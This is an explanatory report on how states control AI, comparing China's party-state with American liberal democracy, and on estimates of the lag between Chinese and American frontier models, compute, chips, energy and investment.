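# China's position in AI, and how authoritarian and liberal democratic control of AI differ

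## What does it mean for a state to control AI?

The world's most capable general AI models come from companies in the United States, and their closest rivals come from companies in China. Neither government built these models, but both regulate the companies that did and can order them to stop doing some things and start doing others. This makes the word "control" ambiguous. A government may own part of a company and have no say over its model, or it may be able to ban a model that it could not run itself. Two governments with the same formal powers may also differ in whether a company, a judge or voters can stop them from using those powers. Distinguishing these kinds of control takes some knowledge of what a model physically is and how a company comes to have one.

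### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. To make one, a company needs data (mostly text, computer code and images), people who can design and debug the process, and compute (processing capacity), which comes mostly from specialised chips. The developers set up a network with an enormous quantity of adjustable numbers and train it by having it predict the next piece of a text. An algorithm measures the error in the prediction and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The process repeats across more text than a person could read in many lifetimes.

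The largest AI training runs probably passed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, which cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to do that many. Developers then refine the model for particular kinds of work, a stage called post-training, which is increasingly the source of recent improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a German news summary of the same assessment.

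The result of all this is a file of model weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on releasing models, treats the weights as the record of everything the model has learned. One example is Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports the company's count of 2.8 trillion weights, while Fortune (2026) reports 2.7 trillion. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

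Anyone who has a model's weights can run, copy and alter it. The company that trained the model can't see what the new holder asks it or cut off their access, and further training can remove the refusals the company built in. Most leading American companies therefore keep their weights on servers they control, where customers send questions and get answers back. An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Nobody can recall those weights after publication, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Closed models are also hard to guard. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security firm Irregular's summary of a study by its chief executive and the research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct routes of attack and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to nation-states.

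Control of a model depends mostly, but not entirely, on who holds the file containing its weights. Running a large model for many users also takes a great deal of compute. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A rival can also acquire a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Laboratories everywhere do some of this, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), but Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of bombarding their models with queries for the purpose. Beijing calls the accusation baseless. It is disputed how much distillation has shortened the capability lag, the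 time between a US model reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model reaching it.

### Ownership, command and access

Harbour is a hypothetical private AI laboratory in an unspecified country. Its founders and a few investment funds hold all the shares. It has trained a good model, keeps the weights on its own machines and sells a chat service to the public. The state has no ownership, in the sense of legal title, because it holds no shares in the company and no rights in the model.

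The regulator orders Harbour to withdraw the service and tells the app stores to remove it. Harbour complies because the law requires it to. The state does not need to own shares in Harbour to have command, which is the ability to compel the holder of a thing.

A month later, the interior ministry wants to use the model to read several million intercepted messages. The withdrawal order doesn't give it access, meaning the ability to use the model. Whether it gets access depends on facts that have little to do with the regulator's power to ban. Harbour might sell the ministry a subscription whose terms prohibit surveillance. A statute might require Harbour to hand over a copy of the weights, in which case the state's command over Harbour would give it access. Or Harbour might have published the weights the year before. The ministry could then download them like anybody else, without an order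 or a contract, but the regulator's ban would no longer reach copies on computers abroad.

Owning part of a company, having the power to command it and using that power don't always go together. A state with a tenth of Harbour's shares might get a dividend but no say in how the company is run. Some orders are also easier to enforce than others. An official can check fairly easily whether a company has taken a service down, but an order to build a better model is much harder to enforce, since nobody knows how much better the engineers could have done. A government may also have a legal power it has never used. For each country, it therefore helps to ask separately what the state owns, what it can command and what it has actually done.

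### Liberal democracy and the party-state

Almost any state could issue the withdrawal order, but political systems differ in what Harbour and others can do about it afterwards. In a liberal democracy, Harbour can take the regulator to court, before a judge whose job does not depend on the regulator's superiors, and the judge may suspend the order. Newspapers can print the order and ask who wanted it. Harbour's users may also be able to sue if the order breaches a right that binds the government. The responsible minister will eventually face voters who can choose another party. Authoritarian governments lack these checks, or have versions of them that the rulers can override when something important is at stake.

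Political scientists base their measures of democracy on much the same things. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, defines an electoral democracy as a state with free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, parties that can form and compete, and reasonable freedom of speech, media and association. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that effectively check the executive, and a rule of law that protects equal civil liberties. The report puts China in the least democratic category, closed autocracy, which has no multiparty elections for the executive and lacks these basic freedoms.

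In the United States, parties compete for government offices. The winning party has no formal authority, as a party, over generals or judges, and it gives up the offices when it loses. China is a party-state, in which the Communist Party directs the state, the courts and the army, and leaves administration to the government. The US Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) describes how this works. At every level down to small towns, the Party leader outranks the head of government, so a provincial Party secretary outranks the governor. The armed forces formally serve the Party rather than the country. A Party commission oversees the supreme court, the prosecutors and the ministries for police and state security. The legislature appoints top government leaders and passes laws, but its members come from candidate lists that the Party draws up.

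The Chinese constitution is fairly open about state control. In NPC Observer's English translation, *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2023), Article 1 names Party leadership as the system's "defining feature". Article 11 promises to protect private business but also gives the state "oversight and control" over it. Article 13 calls private property inviolable but lets the state requisition it in the public interest, with compensation. The US Fifth Amendment also lets the government take property for public use if it pays. The text on property is therefore a poor guide to how the two systems differ, and who hears an owner's complaint matters more.

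AI companies in China usually deal first with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. Before launching a generative AI service for the Chinese public, a company must complete a filing, which consists of registration and a security assessment. The CAC is both a Party and a state body. A 2018 government notice described it as one institution with two nameplates, according to *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* describes the Party body as the executive arm of a commission that China's leader, Xi Jinping, chairs. In the US, the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST.

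In 2021 the CAC showed what it could do to a company that the state did not own. Two days after the ride-hailing firm DiDi raised $4.4 billion by selling shares in New York, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and suspended new user registrations. It soon ordered app stores to drop DiDi's apps. DigiChina read existing law as not requiring approval for such a share sale, and the CAC published a draft rule on foreign listings eight days after it started the review. More than a year later it fined DiDi $1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on grounds of national security. The CAC's own provisions allow for hearings and appeals, at least on paper. The dispute was about data and a stock listing, so it isn't direct evidence of how the CAC would treat an AI model. But it matches Harbour's first morning almost exactly, since in both cases a firm with private shareholders was ordered to withdraw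 a product for reasons that outsiders could not fully read.

### From the 2017 plan to Kimi K3

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national AI plan that set goals for 2020 and 2025 and aimed to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). It did so through export controls, which are rules that forbid sending a technology abroad or require a licence to do so. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost less than similar American ones and upset stock markets around the world (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*,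 2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, 2026). K3 came close to the leading American models, and Moonshot published its weights eleven days later.

The government's AI plan followed Chinese technology companies at least as much as it led them. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) observed in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that these companies had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set any targets. The plan itself has a "market-dominant" principle that leaves the choice of technical route largely to firms. The state is also made up of many bodies. Ifri (2022), a French institute of international relations, calls those that govern China's internet a "noodle bowl", and Justin Hendrix, host of a Tech Policy Press podcast, criticised as very simplistic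 the idea that things work by Xi issuing dictates. DiDi evidently did not treat every official wish as law, since it went ahead with its New York listing after the CAC had asked it to wait.

Accounts of China's government can overstate how divided it is. In 2010, the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* described power in China as "diffuse, complex, and at times highly competitive". The service's 2026 primer describes how Xi Jinping broke with custom by taking third terms in his Party and state posts, and how his purge of senior officers has left only one actively serving under him on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Chinese ministries and companies still want different things and sometimes get them, but they seem to lack a dependable way to overrule the top leadership once it has decided.

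The United States also commands private firms, so it is a mistake to treat it as the ideal type of a democracy and judge China against that. When it issued the October 2022 chip rules, the restrictions on manufacturing equipment took effect the day they were filed. The public had 60 days to comment, too late to delay those restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security did publish the rules and cite the statute behind them, which is more than Chinese regulators did in DiDi's case.

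The checks on American presidents have also weakened. The United States had been rated a liberal democracy for more than fifty years until Nord and colleagues reclassified it as an electoral democracy in V-Dem's ratings for 2025. Its score on their liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. The steepest drop was in the legislature's constraints on the executive, from 0.86 to 0.61 in a single year. The score for judicial constraints slipped from 0.90 to 0.84. The election scores held steady, but V-Dem reassesses them only in election years, so they still reflect the 2024 vote.

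Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, concluded that the United States had lost its liberal components. That seems too strong for the courts, which score 0.84, and V-Dem's own table marks the country as a borderline case that might still belong in the higher class. George Soros's foundation is one of V-Dem's many funders, alongside the World Bank and the US National Science Foundation, and the broadcaster KTVZ reports that some right-wing critics dismiss the scores as "Soros-funded" for that reason. The funding does not show that any score is wrong. A better reason for caution is that the scores turn expert judgements into numbers, so a fall this quick may partly reflect how alarmed the experts were. Even so, if the scores are roughly right, an American laboratory in Harbour's position still has courts worth going to, but much less reason than in 2023 to expect help from Congress.

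## How far behind the United States are Chinese AI models?

In December 2026 the best Chinese models are probably about six months behind the best American models that the public can use. Credible estimates range from roughly four months to nine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's September article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months as American restrictions on chips and distillation tighten.

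Some of the year's headlines are hard to reconcile with this. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. In October Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put the gap at about 3%. Later that month the best Chinese model scored about a fifth below the leading model on an independent index. These figures come from different tests and definitions of the gap, and some are much better guides than others.

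### The newest models on one index

The independent index comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs the same nine tests on every model and combines the results into one score out of 100. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. The scores below date from 27 October, except Qwen4-Max's, which was added in mid-November according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

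| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI (US) | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google (US) | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 46 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba (China) | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 32 |

American companies have released newer models since then. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, second in November, so the table, if anything, understates the American lead.

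Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers coding and other work at a computer's command line. But on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions from many disciplines, it scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. On scientific research tasks, it scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

Moonshot had not yet published the weights of K3.1 Pro when Artificial Analysis tested it. The best Chinese models available for download were the two that scored 32, below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at 36. An assessment of Chinese models in October therefore depended heavily on whether it included those that could not be downloaded.

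DeepSeek's low place also needs a caveat, because V4.1 Flash is the smallest model in its series and a larger V4.1 Pro is to follow, according to 刘's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (2026). In early November, 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reported that DeepSeek seemed to be trying out the Pro version on some users. It passed 32 of the 50 tasks in one developer's private test, compared with 24 for the August model, which is thin evidence of improvement.

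Converting a 12-point gap on an index into months requires putting models of different ages on one scale, as the US government's testing body does.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI (2026) uses an approach from item response theory, the statistics of school examinations. Marks are enough to rank pupils who all sit the same paper, but if some papers are harder than others, a statistician has to estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together. CAISI treats AI models as the pupils and test tasks as the questions.

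Each model gets one number for its ability, θ, and each task gets one number for its difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. As ability rises above difficulty, the chance approaches 1, quickly at first and then more slowly. CAISI runs the models, records which tasks each one solves, and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The five subject areas count equally in this fit, however many tests each contains. CAISI then plots ability against release date and draws one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The capability lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines.

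CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, on 1 May 2026. The nine tests gave these results against OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | rewrite software in another language | 78% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fix bugs in real software | 81% | 74% |
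| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |

V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's ability scale, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The trend lines were also about eight months apart.

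CAISI's scores work like chess ratings, so a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro therefore multiplies them by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. Dividing by 14 gives V4 Pro odds of about 0.28 to 1, which is a 22% chance. CAISI gives each score a margin of 28 points either way, so the true multiple could plausibly be from about 11 to 18.

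None of the individual tests shows a 14-fold gap in the odds of success overall, unless one counts the perfect score on OTIS-AIME. The hacking results, 71% against 32%, differ about fivefold in odds, and the bug-fixing results only one and a half times. This is partly because every test mixes tasks that both models nearly always solve with tasks that neither can, which narrows the gap between their total scores. But V4 Pro's abilities were also uneven, which a single number doesn't show. It was practically level with GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but far behind in hacking and abstract puzzles. Those two areas each rest on one test and together make up two fifths of the weight, so someone who cared mainly about mathematics and science could reasonably estimate a lag shorter than eight months.

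### Tests of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, has separately measured the lag in cyber tasks. In his newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark quotes its finding that recent open models perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute measured a lag of six to ten months. On its 70 tests of narrow skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. That puts V4 Pro about five to eight months behind, which is reasonably close to CAISI's figure.

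The lag was longer when a model had to chain many skills into a complete attack on a simulated network. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been the leader when it was released.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together within a week of its launch. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32% on ExploitBench, a public test of 41 tasks in exploiting known software flaws, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. These results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests, but they suggest that the American lead had not disappeared, at least in this field. American models also kept improving, and in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*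 announcement reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench.

### Epoch's index and the two meanings of "behind"

Epoch AI also estimates each model's overall ability from its results on many tests. By this estimate, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months.

The lag grew in the second half of 2025, as four Chinese models scored about the same on Epoch's index while the frontier advanced. Alibaba released models in July and September that both score 145.3. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, scores 145.1, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December, scores 144.6. All four are slightly below OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025 and scores 146.8, though the differences are well within the margins of error. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November.

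Kimi K3 fell outside that range. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) computed a preliminary score of 155.5 for it from the tests available in July. This put it between two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before it. The estimated lag depended heavily on the index, since scaling01 ran the same analysis that week on the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 then ranked third in the world, and found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

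The blogger preferred Epoch's five-month estimate because people choose the weights in the Artificial Analysis index by hand, and in July more than half the weight went to agent tasks and short coding problems. Epoch's statistical method accounts for how hard each test is and how well it separates models of similar ability. This is a fair argument. The Artificial Analysis index is still useful, since many customers want those coding and agent tasks done, but a ranking of everyday usefulness is the wrong measure of the limits of a country's best model.

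On any index, the lag can also be measured in two ways. Nearly all published estimates look backward, measuring how long ago an American model had the ability that the best Chinese model has now. A forward estimate predicts how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model. The two agree only if both sides advance at the same steady pace. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model with an estimated score of 161, to a limited group in April 2026. From the trend lines in July, scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach that score about 11 months later, and Moonshot or Z.ai after nearly nine if each kept up its own recent pace. Forward estimates are less reliable because they are forecasts, but they are more relevant to government officials who want to know how long an American advantage will last.

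### Flattering tests and secret ones

According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old, while in CAISI's tests it matched models about eight months old. The difference comes from which tests each side counted, since developers report the tests they do well on. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, so nothing suggests that DeepSeek made up its numbers or that CAISI ran the model badly.

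Kimi K3's launch followed the same pattern. Moonshot published 35 test results, in which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tests were of vision or agent work, and none covered hacking, biology or serious mathematics. K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on Epoch's hard mathematics problems. In November Alibaba announced coding results that put Qwen4-Max ahead of both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Qwen4-Max scored three points below K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. American companies also choose their tests, so a claim by OpenAI or Anthropic to have built the world's best model deserves the same skepticism.

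CAISI's results may be biased in the opposite direction. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the US government has some interest in the results because it restricts chip sales to China. Some of CAISI's tests are also secret, including PortBench, which CAISI wrote and outsiders can't check. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and noted that the Artificial Analysis index at the time showed a steady gap, while CAISI's chart showed a widening one.

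There is less reason to suspect CAISI of bias than it might seem. Only two of the nine tests were closed to the public, and one of those, ARC-AGI-2, belongs to a private foundation. CAISI took its hacking challenges from a platform developed by Arizona State University, and it committed to its set of tests before it saw any results. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, a finding it would have had reason to leave out if it wanted to discredit the model.

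Keeping tests secret also has a good technical purpose. Once a test is public, its questions and answers can leak into training data, or developers can tune their models to it until the scores are a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Clark suspected that something like this had happened with Kimi K3 and called it "benchmaxxing". In October Artificial Analysis, which is not a government body, rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rests on private questions or withheld answers. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one was 3 points on the previous version and 12 on the new one.

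That jump is about the best available evidence that Chinese models do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar ones. But the new tests are harder as well as more private, and a harder test widens the gaps between strong models even if none of them was trained to do well on the old one. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the jump.

### What a 3% gap means

Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for the gap has fallen faster than any other. In July The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year and 6% in June, apparently based on LiveBench, a ranking of language models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives 9% for May and about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. The state-owned newspaper also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead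 in March and called the gap "effectively closed".

A percentage gap shrinks when a test gets too easy, whether or not the weaker model is catching up. Under CAISI's formula, if GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro stay exactly 460 points apart, the percentage gap between them depends only on the difficulty of the tasks. When GPT-5.5 solves 80% of tasks, V4 Pro solves 22%, a gap of 58 percentage points. When GPT-5.5 solves 99%, V4 Pro solves about 88%, and when GPT-5.5 solves 99.9%, V4 Pro solves nearly 99%. Two models that improve at the same rate will go through these stages on any fixed test. This had already happened in CAISI's competition mathematics, where the largest difference was three percentage points.

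Saturation may not explain all of the decline that Bloomberg Intelligence reported. GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding in June, and K3 was a large improvement on what came before it. But the 3% figure can't be a measure of general ability, because an updated version of V4.1 Flash, the model behind that figure, scored 32 in October, 45% below the leader's 58. DeepSeek had launched V4.1 Flash in September with test results above those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, Franzen (2026) found that early outside evidence supported the model's value for money more than a lead in intelligence.

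### Models that outsiders cannot test

Every figure so far compares models that people outside the company could use, but American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that nobody could evaluate Claude Mythos 5 independently because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Even released models can score below their true ability. Claude Fable 5's safeguards block some requests, and an older model answered in its place in about 8% of the tasks on the Artificial Analysis index.

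Measuring from the day an American company had a capability, rather than the day it sold it, would add about three and a half months to the lag in Anthropic's case. Its employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The first model of similar strength that the public could use, Fable 5, came out on 9 June, 37 days before Kimi K3. This is only one case, and the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later described. Chinese companies also finish models before they release them, but the blogger scaling01 suspects that American companies hold theirs longer, partly because they do more safety testing, and guesses that this alone adds about a month to the lag.

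So the six-month estimate applies to released products. The lag between the two countries' unreleased models is probably longer, but nobody outside the laboratories can say by how much.

### Is the gap closing?

Every broad measure, including those most favorable to China, shows an American lead of months. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Independent tests suggest a larger gap than his current figure, but even their largest estimate is well under two years. The House of Representatives has little reason to flatter Beijing, yet a report published in November by House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes "near-frontier performance", though it attributes much of the progress to distillation.

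It is much less certain that the lag is still shrinking. The best evidence that it did shrink comes from UK AISI, which compared like with like within one field and found that the lag fell by two or three months between 2025 and the middle of 2026. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index also narrowed for a while. The leading American model was 6 points ahead of the best open-weight models in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and 3 points ahead on the version of the index before October's. Then both the tests and the American models changed at about the same time, so the 12-point gap since then can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

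Extrapolating the trends doesn't settle the question either. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's. The size of the gap has changed more than the areas in which Chinese models lag. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics competition but solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. V4 Pro was similarly uneven in the spring. Yu Xiaohui, former head of a Chinese government research academy for information technology, told China Daily that Chinese models are comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

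The July forecasts can soon be checked. On their own trends, Moonshot and Z.ai would reach the level of Mythos Preview on 23 and 31 December 2026, respectively. The forecast for Chinese models as a group is March 2027, with a margin that extends to June. If no Chinese model has reached that level by then, the narrowing of the gap in the first half of 2026 will look less like a trend and more like the effect of one very good model released while American companies were holding back their best.

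## What holds China back in AI, and what helps it?

China's biggest handicap in AI is a shortage of compute. Since 2022 it has acquired about a seventh as much compute as the United States. American export controls limit what it can buy, and its own factories probably can't make up the difference before 2030. Its companies also have much less money to spend than American ones. They have stayed within months of the frontier by engineering efficiently, renting chips abroad, buying smuggled ones and, if American accusations are right, distilling American models. China's advantages are plentiful electricity, a great many researchers and the world's largest manufacturing sector.

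### Compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of all AI compute acquired since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips China makes itself. The estimate relies mainly on customs records, which are informative because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but many are weak.

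Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts China's share of global computing capacity at 21% and the US share at 46%, as Li (2026) reported in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. Wu's figures cover computing capacity in general, so Epoch's count of AI chips more closely measures the computing power a laboratory needs to train a frontier model.

Individual data centres and models also show the difference. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The H100, an American chip that first shipped in 2022, is the usual unit for such comparisons. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that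 advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) compared the largest training runs of 2025. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which took about 1.5 × 10²⁵.

China's large gap in compute produces a capability lag of only about six months, for at least two reasons. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that both countries split their chips many ways, so no American laboratory has the whole national advantage to itself. Rapid growth in the field also shortens the lag. If effective compute at the frontier, counting both more chips and better methods, grows tenfold a year, a laboratory with a fifth of its rival's compute reaches any given level log 5 / log 10 = 0.7 years later, or about eight months. The tenfold rate is only an assumption, but any fast growth rate would keep the lag fairly short.

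### Why China can't simply make its own chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

| Estimates for 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 5.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Their total compute, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 |
| Peak speed of one chip, in quadrillions of 4-bit operations a second | 13.5 (B300) | 2 (Ascend 950) |
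| Transistors per square millimetre | 224 million (Rubin) | 113 million |

Huawei's chips are slower partly because US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and costs more. Epoch doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before the end of the decade. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, cites a similar estimate of about five years from Chinese contacts.

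Memory currently limits Huawei's production even more. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory instead of HBM, which suits only some stages of running a model. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's that year.

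Huawei tries to make up for its weak chips by linking very large numbers of them, up to 8,192 in its newest system. This works best when engineers can keep most data moving only between neighbouring chips. That requires good software, which Huawei doesn't yet have. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

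Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. If Meituan is right, Chinese hardware can train a large model, though with drawbacks. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI still expects Chinese developers to choose Western chips when they can get them for the next few years.

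### Electricity, money and researchers

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. *US vs China*, an unofficial dashboard of public statistics, concludes that a shortage of power limits new American data centres but not Chinese ones. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half, according to Luong. Weak chips use more electricity for the same work, so cheap power offsets part of their disadvantage, but it can't make up for a lack of chips.

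The gap in money is nearly as wide as the gap in compute. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion this year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese spenders, plans to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in the United States, 23.1 times the Chinese figure, according to Stanford's AI Index, which the dashboard quotes. That comparison leaves out government money, which matters more in China. Estimates of Chinese spending are also uncertain. Luong cites two for 2025, one of less than $40 billion and one of $98 billion, though they don't cover the same spending.

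Chinese AI companies can't easily close this gap with revenue from sales. According to Epoch, the six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, and Graylin heard in Shanghai that text assistants bring in little revenue in China. This matters when judging the chip controls, because a company that couldn't afford more chips would be short of them even under free trade.

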